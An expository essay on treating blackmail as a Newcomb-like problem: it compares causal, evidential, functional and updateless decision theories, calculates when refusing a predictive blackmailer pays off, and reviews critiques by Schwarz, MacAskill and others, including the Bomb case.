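# Blackmail as a Newcomb-like problem in decision theory

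## Newcomb's problem, the main decision theories and a basic blackmail case

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. A simple way to decide whether to pay a blackmailer is to compare the payment with the damage from refusing and take the smaller loss. Some decision theorists think this comparison leaves something out when the blackmailer could foresee the answer. If she threatens only people she expects to pay, then whether someone receives a threat depends on how that person makes decisions. This links blackmail to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from the 1960s about a choice that somebody else has already predicted.

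"Blackmail" has a wider meaning in this literature than in ordinary English. A blackmailer is anyone who threatens harm in order to get something, and the target is the agent who must pay or refuse. *Blackmail / Extortion*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion, reserves "blackmail" for threats to publicise information and uses "extortion" as the general term. Decision theorists mostly ignore this distinction, and one of their standard blackmail cases involves a computer virus and no secret.

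### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B.

A predictor, someone who forecasts another agent's choice and acts on the forecast, decided what to put in box B. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has made her forecast and gone by the time the agent chooses. The agent knows all this, and also knows that 99% of her past forecasts were right.

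| | She predicted "only B" | She predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There are two natural ways to read this table. Go down either column and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. Since the prediction lies in the past and one of the columns must be the true one, taking both seems to be the better choice whatever she predicted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, this is an argument from dominance, and Nozick's interest in the puzzle was that it conflicts with another standard principle, which is to maximise expected utility. On that principle the agent weights each outcome by its probability given the choice, and adds up:

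- only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Taking only box B also has the higher expected payoff when the predictor is less accurate. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does the same calculation for a predictor who is right 95% of the time and gets 950,000 for taking only box B and 51,000 for taking both boxes. With these prizes, taking only box B stays ahead for any accuracy above 50.05%.

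People who favour taking one box point out that most of those who did so left with a million, while most of those who took both left with a thousand. Schwarz sets out a reply on behalf of the other side. Imagine a friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether box B is full or empty, and an agent who knows this hardly needs to hear the advice. On this view, the millionaires got their money because box B was already full when they chose. Similarly, business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but upgrading does not make anyone rich. Schwarz reports that philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years with no consensus in sight.

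A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the choice is linked to the outcome by something other than the act's effects, usually a prediction of the choice. The predictor need not be superhuman. In *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, Nate Soares counts every situation in which another agent knows something about how you decide, even if the knowledge is patchy. Blackmail by someone who has studied the target's character would qualify.

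### Four theories of choice

The four theories that matter for blackmail all use expected utility. To evaluate a choice, an agent takes the probability each outcome would have if they made that choice, multiplies it by how much they value the outcome, and adds up the results. The theories disagree about how to understand the "if" and about what the agent is choosing.

Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent chooses the act whose effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act cannot change what is in box B, so the agent uses the same probability p that the box is full for both options. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the agent takes both whatever the value of p.

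Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything else it knows. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so the 99% and 1% in the sums above are correct. Learning that it is about to take only box B would be very good news about what is inside, so the agent takes only box B.

Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The theory comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which compares the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. It would be odd to imagine one calculator displaying a different total while the other stayed the same. The paper argues that it is just as odd to imagine the agent deciding differently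 while the predictor's accurate model of the agent's reasoning gives the same result. An agent who follows FDT therefore lets the prediction vary with the decision, calculates an expected $990,000 from taking only box B against $11,000 from taking both boxes, and takes only box B.

Under **updateless decision theory (UDT)**, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows it. A policy specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In the original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing about the contents of box B, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, and the best act is to take only box B.

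UDT is the older of the last two proposals. Wei Dai sketched it in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which describes an algorithm that chooses its output by evaluating what would follow if it returned that output everywhere it runs. The algorithm never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it has observed. Dai later changed the design so that it selects a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, summarises the revised procedure, which computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the best mapping, and uses it to look up the answer when an input arrives. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find two separate ideas in UDT. The first is that an agent selects a policy, and the second is that it decides for every instance of its algorithm. The second idea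 is also the core of FDT.

FDT and UDT are closely related, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies. Causal decision theorists have a well-developed account of what an act causes, but neither FDT nor UDT has a comparable account of what else would be different if a decision procedure, which is a mathematical object, had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In the standard cases, they stipulate that the prediction would change and the rest of the past would not.

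### The version with transparent boxes

So far EDT, FDT and UDT all lead to the same choice. They no longer all agree if the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher (2006). The predictor now puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, *on seeing box B full*, will take only box B.

Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains why the rule needs that clause. Some agents would take both boxes if they saw that box B was full, but only box B if they saw that it was empty. If the predictor tried to fill box B for exactly those agents who end up taking one box, she would be wrong about these agents whether she filled it or not. The predictor also has to be fallible, at least as far as the agent knows. Otherwise, an agent who sees a full box and considers taking both is considering something that cannot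 happen, which is a separate puzzle.

Suppose the agent sees the million in box B before choosing. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because together they are worth $1,001,000 and box B alone is worth $1,000,000. EDT now recommends taking both as well. Taking only box B was attractive because it would have been evidence that the box held the million, but the agent already knows what the box contains.

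An agent who follows UDT does not start from the full box. There are two things the agent might see and two possible responses to each, which makes four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they are worth the following before anyone looks:

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| take only B | take both | $990,010 |
| take only B | take only B | $990,000 |
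| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take only B | $10,010 |

The top row has the highest expected payoff. It yields $1,000,000 in the 99% of cases where the predictor is right and fills the box, and $1,000 in the 1% where she is wrong and leaves it empty. So when the agent sees a full box, the agent takes only that box and leaves the $1,000.

FDT recommends the same act through a similar calculation. An agent who sees the million considers what would be true if its decision procedure, given the sight of a full box, returned "take both". The predictor would probably have foreseen this, and the agent would probably be looking at an empty box.

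| | Original version | Transparent version, box B full |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| EDT | only box B | both boxes |
| FDT | only box B | only box B |
| UDT | only box B | only box B |

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who consider the transparent version think it rational to take both boxes. They still defend taking only one, partly because agents who take both fare worse. A competent predictor will foresee that followers of CDT and EDT take both, so those agents will almost never see a full box.

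### A basic blackmail case

The simplest blackmail case has the same ingredients. A blackmailer is able to harm a target, at some cost to herself. Paying her costs the target d, the demand. If she carries out the threat, the target loses h, the harm, and h is larger than d. Carrying it out costs the blackmailer c. Events run in this order:

1. The blackmailer predicts what the target would do on receiving the threat.
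2. If she expects him to pay, she makes the threat. If she expects him to refuse, she does nothing.
3. A target who receives the threat either pays or refuses.
4. If he pays, the harm does not happen. If he refuses, it does.

| | Target | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target pays | −d | +d |
| Threat, target refuses | −h | −c |

By the time the blackmailer reaches step 4, carrying it out only hurts her, so the published cases make it automatic. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail, she has information that incriminates both parties and has written a program that will publish it. Once she starts the program, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours will stop it, and publication costs each of them $1,000,000. In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, the target is an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and the blackmailer uses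 a virus that will crash the market unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. A crash costs each side at least $150 million.

The blackmailer is selective because carrying out a threat costs her money. If she thinks the target will pay with probability p, a threat brings her p × d on average and costs her (1 − p) × c, so it is worth making only when p is greater than c/(c + d). This threshold is about 99.9% in Mechanical Blackmail. With the stock-market figures it is 60%, or more if the crash is worse than the minimum, although Soares and Fallenstein also make their blackmailer very risk-averse. If carrying out threats cost her nothing, she could threaten everyone and see who paid, and her predictions would hardly matter.

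*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) gives a version without a program or a virus, in which a woman blackmails a man over an indiscretion. If he refuses and reveals the scheme, his secret comes out and she is exposed as a blackmailer. Both would prefer that he pay quietly, and she knows this when she decides whether to approach him.

Schwarz presents that story alongside the transparent boxes, and the two cases have the same structure. In each, a predictor predicts how the agent would respond to seeing something, and that prediction determines whether the agent sees it.

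| | Transparent boxes | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| What the predictor forecasts | the choice on seeing box B full | the choice on receiving the threat |
| What she does with the forecast | fills box B if she expects "only B" | makes the threat if she expects "pay" |
| Better act once the agent has seen the result | take both, by $1,000 | pay, by h − d |
| Agents who seldom see that result | those who would take both | those who would refuse |

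The original version of Newcomb's problem is less like blackmail than the transparent-box version is, because the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did, whereas a target who has received a threat knows what the blackmailer did. Blackmail is simpler than the transparent-box version in that the target has a decision to make only if threatened, so there are only two policies to compare, paying and refusing.

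The bottom two rows show a difference between the two problems. Agents who would take both boxes, the locally better choice, rarely see a welcome full box, while agents who would pay the blackmailer, also the locally better choice, are the ones who receive an unwelcome threat.

Like the box case, the blackmail case needs a predictor who can be wrong. If she never errs, a target who would refuse never receives a threat, so it is unclear what it means to ask whether he should refuse one he has received. Schwarz therefore assumes a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible, and Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a perfect predictor but later give her a small error rate. A threat will then occasionally reach someone who is inclined to refuse it. Decision theorists disagree about whether that person, once threatened, should give any weight to the fact that people who refuse are seldom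 threatened.

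## The case for refusing: the threat depends on the target's policy

Defenders of refusal argue that a target should refuse even after receiving the threat, because a blackmailer who can predict how people will respond seldom threatens those who would refuse. The argument is easiest to follow from the point of view of someone designing the target.

Soares and Fallenstein take up that position in Counterfactual Blackmail, their case of the artificial agent that trades on the stock market. The blackmailer is an AI researcher with a reputation for honesty. She has a copy of the agent's source code and can use it to predict the agent's behaviour perfectly. If she deploys her virus, she sends the agent a message that proves she has done so and demands payment.

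Suppose the message has arrived and the agent follows CDT. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million or more, so the agent pays. The researcher could work this out from the code, which is why she deployed the virus. If the code had been for an agent that refuses, she would not have deployed it, and the agent would have lost nothing.

Programmers who knew about the researcher would therefore build an agent that refuses, even if they followed CDT themselves, because the code they write helps cause her prediction. An agent that follows CDT would also pay to bind itself to refuse, if it could do so before she obtained its code. CDT recommends paying her only after the message has arrived.

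### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should choose among policies before it takes any observation into account, as UDT does. In Counterfactual Blackmail, an agent whose policy is to pay loses $100 million, while one whose policy is to refuse loses nothing. An agent that chooses the best policy therefore refuses when it sees the message.

They also give a general argument for choosing among policies. One available policy is "wait for the observation, then do whatever looks best." An agent that chooses among policies will usually pick this one, because it is the best policy in most situations, but can pick another when that would do better. So if we judge agents by their average result before anything is observed, this agent never does worse than one that always waits for the observation, and sometimes does better.

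The mathematics is hard to fault, since the best item on a list is at least as good as any other item on it. But the argument depends on the assumption that the average before the observation is the right standard. Defenders of paying reject this assumption because they think it absurd for a target who has already received the threat to reason as if it might not have come.

To make her forecast, the researcher has to work out what the agent would do if it saw the virus running. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a refusing agent acts as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only a step in her forecast. This makes the earlier standpoint look less odd.

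### Mechanical Blackmail step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to Mechanical Blackmail, where a program will publish incriminating information unless the target pays. The target has received a letter saying that the program is running. The blackmailer started the program because she predicted that he would pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares first assume that her predictions are perfect.

A target who follows CDT cannot change the fact that the program is running, so he compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays.

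A target who follows EDT pays too. He already knows the prediction from the letter, as he would from seeing inside the transparent boxes, so his choice gives him no further evidence about it and he compares the same two losses.

A target who follows FDT considers the output of his decision procedure when its input is "I have received the letter". He compares two hypotheticals:

- The procedure returns "pay". The blackmailer, who is forecasting this very output, expects him to pay. She starts the program, the letter comes, and he loses $1,000.
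- The procedure returns "refuse". The blackmailer expects him to refuse and does not start the program. No letter comes, and he loses nothing.

He prefers the second hypothetical, so he refuses.

| | What CDT and EDT compare | What FDT compares |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | threat made, −$1,000 | threat made, −$1,000 |
| Refuse | threat made, −$1,000,000 | no threat, $0 |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this target takes his letter into account, though he may seem to ignore it, because he uses it to decide which question to ask. Without a letter, he would be considering what his procedure should return when there is no letter. He does not, however, assume that the letter would arrive whichever output he imagines.

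The target also wouldn't want to switch to CDT for the day and pay. If his decision procedure made that switch whenever he received a letter, he would be someone who pays, and the blackmailer would have foreseen it. Yudkowsky and Soares count this stability as a merit because they doubt that a theory can be the right account of rational choice if it advises people to stop using it.

### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

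Refusers receive threats only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, so the case for refusing depends on how often she makes one.

Let q1 be the probability that she threatens a target whose policy is to pay, and q0 the probability that she threatens a target whose policy is to refuse. The first policy has an expected loss of q1 × d, where d is the demand. The second has an expected loss of q0 × h, where h is the harm. Refusing is the better policy when

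q0 × h < q1 × d

or, put another way, when q0/q1 is smaller than d/h. If she threatens everyone who would pay, then q1 is 1 and the break-even error rate is simply the demand divided by the harm.

| | Counterfactual Blackmail | Mechanical Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Harm | $150 million | $1,000,000 |
| Refusing is better if she threatens fewer than this share of refusers | about 67% | 0.1% |

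The two break-even rates differ so much because the demand is a much larger fraction of the harm in Counterfactual Blackmail than in Mechanical Blackmail. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent saves $100 million by refusing and risks $150 million. If the researcher wrongly threatened 60% of agents that refuse, refusing agents would lose $90 million on average, which is less than the demand. The $150 million is a minimum, and if the crash cost the agent $1 billion, the break-even rate would be 10%. In Mechanical Blackmail, the target saves $1,000 by refusing and risks a thousand times as much, so refusing is better for him only if mistakes are extremely rare.

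Yudkowsky and Soares consider two error rates for their case. At 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. They also write that FDT recommends paying if the rate is 0.011%. This cannot be what they meant, because a refuser would then lose only $110 on average. The figure looks like a slip for 0.11%, which gives an average loss of $1,100. These calculations also assume that losing $1,000,000 is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000. The break-even rate would be below 0.1% for someone whom the larger loss would ruin.

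FDT therefore does not recommend refusing every blackmailer who is good at predicting. If a blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail predicts both payers and refusers with 99% accuracy, a policy of refusing loses $10,000 on average and a policy of paying loses $990, so FDT recommends paying. When the blackmailer is equally accurate about both kinds of target, refusing is the better policy only if that accuracy exceeds 99.9%, though 60% is enough in Counterfactual Blackmail. In Newcomb's problem, FDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. The threshold is much higher in Mechanical Blackmail because refusing risks $1 million to save $1,000, whereas taking one box gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1 million.

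A dispute in the comments under *On Functional Decision Theory* depends on this arithmetic. Schwarz had objected that FDT recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer even when paying $1 would avert ruin. A commenter replied that FDT does recommend paying if the blackmailer is fallible and the demand is small enough. Schwarz answered that FDT would still recommend refusing if the blackmailer were sufficiently reliable. Both are right, because if ruin costs $100,000, the break-even error rate is one in 100,000, and FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer errs less often than that.

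In Mechanical Blackmail, a threat against a refuser costs the blackmailer money as well, but whether her self-interest keeps her errors low enough depends on how many people refuse. Suppose that 90 of 100 targets would pay, and that she threatens all of them along with 0.5% of those who would refuse. She collects $90,000 and expects to lose $50,000 through her mistakes, so she continues. Each refuser has an expected loss of $5,000, five times what a payer loses. If half of the targets were refusers, the same error rate would cost her more than she collected, so refusing is safer when many others also refuse.

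### What the forecast has to track

Counting how often payers and refusers receive threats can give misleading estimates of q1 and q0. Suppose a blackmailer picks her targets by age and income because older, richer people are more likely to pay. She will threaten refusers less often than payers. But a rich, elderly target who resolves to refuse will receive just as many threats as before, because she doesn't take his resolve into account when predicting whether he will pay. For him q0 equals q1, and since the harm is larger than the demand, he should pay.

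The rule therefore requires the rates at which this target would receive threats under each policy. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the distinction with two calculators that happen to be pink. If one had been green, the other would still be pink, but two calculators doing the same sum must agree. FDT counts only the second kind of connection. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the version of the theory published in a philosophy journal, calls this subjunctive dependence, in which different implementations of one function give the same result for logical reasons, even when neither affects the other.

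Real predictors may well be closer to the blackmailer who goes by age and income. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes Newcomb predictors that could exist with present technology. They would use statistical patterns in facts such as people's ages and course grades, and would be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational against such a predictor. Similarly, a target would have little reason to refuse a blackmailer who predicts this way.

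Intermediate cases are harder. A blackmailer might rely on how people with the target's education have responded in the past, and those people might have reasoned much as he does. It is then unclear whether she is predicting the output of his decision procedure or only how people of his type behave. To settle this, FDT would need an account, which it lacks, of what else changes when a procedure's output changes.

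### Supposing that a function has a different output

This gap is the main technical objection to FDT. The target has to suppose first that his decision procedure returns "pay" and then that it returns "refuse". But the procedure is a mathematical function, which has only one output for a given input, so at least one of the suppositions could not have been true, just as 6,288 + 1,048 could not have equaled 7,000.

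A counterpossible is a conditional that starts from an impossibility. On the standard account of conditionals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every counterpossible is trivially true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On this account, it is true that we would have been surprised if he had succeeded, and equally true that his success would have cured sick children in Afghanistan. The same problem would arise for a target whose procedure in fact returns "pay". It would be true that no threat would have come if the procedure had returned "refuse", and also true that a threat would have come and ruined him, so he could not base a decision on these conditionals.

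Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, raises more specific worries in *On Functional Decision Theory*, including one about probabilities. A target who supposes that the function has a different output presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, but elementary arithmetic may entail the function's actual output. His beliefs under the supposition would then break the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers their theory as well as CDT, but the theorem assumes probabilities that obey those laws.

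Another worry is that if the procedure gave a different answer to this blackmailer, it might also give different answers to other blackmailers, or in Newcomb's problem. FDT might then recommend refusing here because of what a different choice would gain the target in some other problem.

Schwarz also points out that FDT judges refusal by situations in which there is nothing to refuse. In the hypothetical where the procedure returns "refuse", a perfect predictor sends no letter. If the predictor errs 0.09% of the time, situations without a letter still get 99.91% of the weight. Schwarz concludes that FDT cannot be a view about what would happen if the target refused, because in that case the target would certainly be refusing. Schwarz recommends stating the theory openly as the view that an act is as good as things would be if FDT recommended it.

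Soares answers this last point in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a set of replies to a correspondent. He argues, as the title suggests, that a good decision rules out the bad outcome. If the target would refuse, a threat from a perfect predictor is inconsistent with how he decides, so it is unsurprising that the benefit of refusing appears where there is no threat to refuse. Other deterrents work the same way. A guard dog that burglars know about is worth having even if it never bites anyone. But the owner gets the dog before the burglars come, while the target decides after the letter has arrived, so the comparison will not persuade someone who thinks the target should pay.

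Yudkowsky and Soares regard the general difficulty with counterpossibles as technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is likely to be a contradiction. This seems to me the weaker of their replies, because mathematicians do not know which of the two is impossible, whereas a committed follower of FDT may be nearly certain what his decision procedure returns.

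Their better reply is that a follower of FDT does not need a general theory of the impossible. He only has to answer narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if his procedure had a different output, and people answer such questions fairly well. They add that CDT has the same problem, since a follower of CDT who faces a perfect predictor imagines the predictor getting it wrong. Schwarz denies that CDT requires imagining anything impossible. To consider refusing, a follower of CDT can imagine that his procedure does return "refuse", which is possible because a fallible blackmailer could have misjudged him.

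### Attempts to make the supposition precise

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses one method that uses graphs and one that searches for proofs. The graph method needs a diagram of how everything else depends on the agent's algorithm, including forecasts by people who have only a rough model of the agent, and nobody knows a general way to draw one.

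The proof method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that some policy leads to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In a blackmail case with the stock-market figures, the best outcome is losing nothing. There is no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but there is one for refusing, because the blackmailer is predicting the same algorithm and would find that it refuses. The method therefore selects refusal.

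Soares and Fallenstein explain that the method has serious limits. It requires unlimited computing power, and it needs a proof that a policy leads to a definite outcome, so it cannot handle a blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time. It can also go wrong when used to evaluate another program. If that program always returns "low", one can prove that it never returns "medium". Since anything follows from a falsehood, one can then prove that returning "medium" would lead to the best possible outcome, even if "high" is the better choice. An agent using the method avoids this error when evaluating its own choices, because if it could prove that it would reject a policy, it would adopt that policy, a contradiction.

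Work on the logic has progressed somewhat since. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, directly addresses FDT's need for counterpossibles. Huang and Wen provide a system in which counterpossibles are not trivially true, though they do not apply it to decision theory. They separate impossibilities that leave classical logic intact, such as gold having a different atomic number, from contradictions. In their system, "if the procedure had returned 'refuse', no threat would have come" can be true while the opposite conditional is false. But the system does not determine which of the two is true, and FDT needs that answer, along with probabilities.

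### Refusing without impossible suppositions

For ordinary blackmail, someone who defends refusing may not need any of this. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) distinguish FDT's idea of choosing a policy without taking the observation as given from its idea of treating logical connections as if they were causal. They show that the first idea, combined with either CDT or EDT, is enough to recommend taking one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

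The same holds for a blackmailer who has studied the target. The target's policy is a fact about his character or his code, and it causally influences the blackmailer's forecast. One could measure q1 and q0 in an experiment that randomly assigns policies to targets before the blackmailer examines them. MacDermott and colleagues propose this method for obtaining the model that a policy-choosing version of CDT requires. They cannot say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT would discover logical connections. The reply does not extend to every threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer works from an old copy of the target's code, this version of CDT still pays.

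There is now working code that chooses policies against a predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a test on Newcomb's problem.

In the infra-Bayesian experiment, the predictor reads the agent's policy with an accuracy that the experimenters vary. The agent consistently finds the best policy, which is to take both boxes when the predictor is close to guessing and one box when she is accurate enough. The agent's model of the world takes the policy as an input, so the agent never has to suppose that a function returns something other than its actual output. A model of blackmail could also take the policy as an input and make the chance of a threat depend on it.

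Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what performing well means. He proposes judging a theory by how a population would fare if someone imposed it on all the members, for instance through education. By that measure, the claim that refusers do better is an ordinary causal claim, provided the education comes before the blackmailer's forecasts. Someone who thinks a threatened target should pay can accept this claim and still deny that it settles what the target should do now.

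CDT itself can also support refusal. Neal argues that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a person facing the boxes cannot tell whether he is the participant or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so CDT then recommends taking only that box.

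In blackmail cases, what this reasoning recommends depends on the stakes. Suppose the target thinks he is equally likely to be the real target or the simulation, cares only about the real target's losses, and expects the real target to pay if threatened. If he is the simulation, refusing prevents the threat and saves the amount demanded. If he is the real target, refusing costs him the harm minus the demand. In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing is equally likely to save $100 million or lose an extra $50 million, so CDT recommends refusing. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing is equally likely to save $1,000 or lose an extra $999,000, so CDT recommends paying.

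## The case for paying once the threat has been made

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a target who has already received a blackmail threat should pay. In his example, a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1.

Two stipulations rule out the usual reasons for refusing. As before, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. The target is also certain, with good reason, that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot earn him a reputation that deters future blackmailers. He only has to compare paying $1 with being ruined.

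If the blackmailer is reliable enough, FDT still recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already been threatened. The target would prefer that the threat had never come, but that is not one of his options.

Suppose that ruin costs the target $100,000 and that the blackmailer mistakenly threatens one refuser in a million. By the break-even rule, refusing is the better policy, since it loses 10 cents on average and paying loses $1. But a target who still refuses after the threat arrives loses $99,999 more than if he had paid, and the only offsetting benefit is the 90 cents that the policy was expected to save him beforehand.

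Schwarz admits that this objection is weak. Critics of FDT think it insane to refuse, while its defenders think it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Critics have therefore looked for a general principle behind their intuition and questioned whether refusers really fare better.

### Good dispositions and irrational acts

People who would pay can accept most of the case for refusing. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that irrationality is sometimes an advantage, as it is for a target whom blackmailers expect to refuse. One commenter suggested that the advantage comes only from other people *thinking* you are irrational. Schwarz replied that when a good predictor is involved, there is also a sense in which it would be better to be irrational, and always to have been.

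None of this makes it rational to refuse. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) explains why, using moral philosophy's distinction between evaluating acts and evaluating characters, rules or dispositions. The best disposition may sometimes produce an act that is not the best one available. He compares chess, where a player who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, will do better than one who thinks only about checkmate, but the winner is still whoever delivers checkmate.

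MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate both acts and dispositions. The best disposition may then be to refuse blackmail, since other people can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with. Once a threat has been made, however, the right act is still to pay. He sees no contradiction, because one verdict is about a disposition and the other is about an act. Someone who refuses to pay is acting irrationally, but from a disposition that it was rational to have.

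On this reading, FDT addresses a different question from CDT and EDT, namely which procedure is best for an agent to run. An act is then right if that procedure produces it. MacAskill finds the same structure in rule consequentialism, a moral theory that judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow those rules. Under such a theory, an act can be right even when everyone can see that another act would turn out better.

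Abram Demski, who works on UDT and related theories, replied in the comments under MacAskill's critique that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Demski also counts it in FDT's favour that its followers would not want to switch to another theory. Under MacAskill's distinction, followers of CDT may want to switch, but this is a problem only for someone who already believes that a theory of rational action should recommend itself as a procedure.

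### Guaranteed payoffs and the Bomb case

MacAskill thinks FDT violates the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain about the state of the world and what each act would yield should choose the act with the highest payoff. There is nothing to average over, so the method of calculating expected utility should not matter. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target who is sure that the program is running and that only payment will stop it meets these conditions, so under the principle he should pay.

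MacAskill's own example is called Bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast the choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and no bomb if she predicted Left. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so had planted the bomb. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again.

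CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's procedure returns "Left", the simulation almost certainly returned "Left" too, so there is no bomb and nothing to pay. If it returns "Right", the agent loses $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation much less plausible than even the worst recommendations critics have found in CDT or EDT.

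MacAskill defends the principle against the objection that it never applies because nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. He answers that anything in an agent's evidence has probability one, and that a principle about near-certainty would serve the same purpose.

Bomb has the payoffs of a blackmail case:

| | Blackmail | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| If the predictor expects the agent to give in | she makes the threat | she puts a bomb in Left |
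| If she expects the agent not to give in | no threat, no loss | Left is empty, no loss |
| Giving in | pay the demand | take Right for $100 |
| Not giving in | suffer the harm | take Left and burn |

Unlike a blackmailer, the predictor in Bomb wants nothing from the agent, since she is dead and will never see the $100. Many people dislike rewarding a blackmailer, which may explain part of the appeal of refusing. Bomb removes that motive and leaves only the link between the forecast and the choice. This makes it a purer test of FDT than a blackmail letter, though we learn less from it about what people think of blackmail.

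The other difference is that a blackmailer forecasts how the target will respond to the threat, whereas MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent sees. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, points out in the comments that if the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. In that case, an agent who sees a bomb must be facing the one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and even UDT recommends paying the $100. UDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too. A commenter on Heighn's *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) remarks that Bomb is a blackmail problem in that version.

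Another commenter there pointed out that the predictor cannot be accurate about every agent. If an agent always did the opposite of what the predictor's note said, the prediction would be wrong whenever the note was honest. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem needs a special clause for a similar reason, and the same clause fixes Bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) has the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. FDT still recommends Left in this version, so the flaw in the original wording does not answer the objection to FDT.

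### Judging the choice from before the prediction

Demski accepts that FDT recommends Left but denies that this is bizarre. Demski argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, called its construction. We should then judge a theory by the results its followers can expect under the whole construction, using the probabilities that hold before anyone sees the note. By MacAskill's numbers, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left pays nothing and lives. Demski compares the remaining case to that of a gambler who takes a bet at those odds, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

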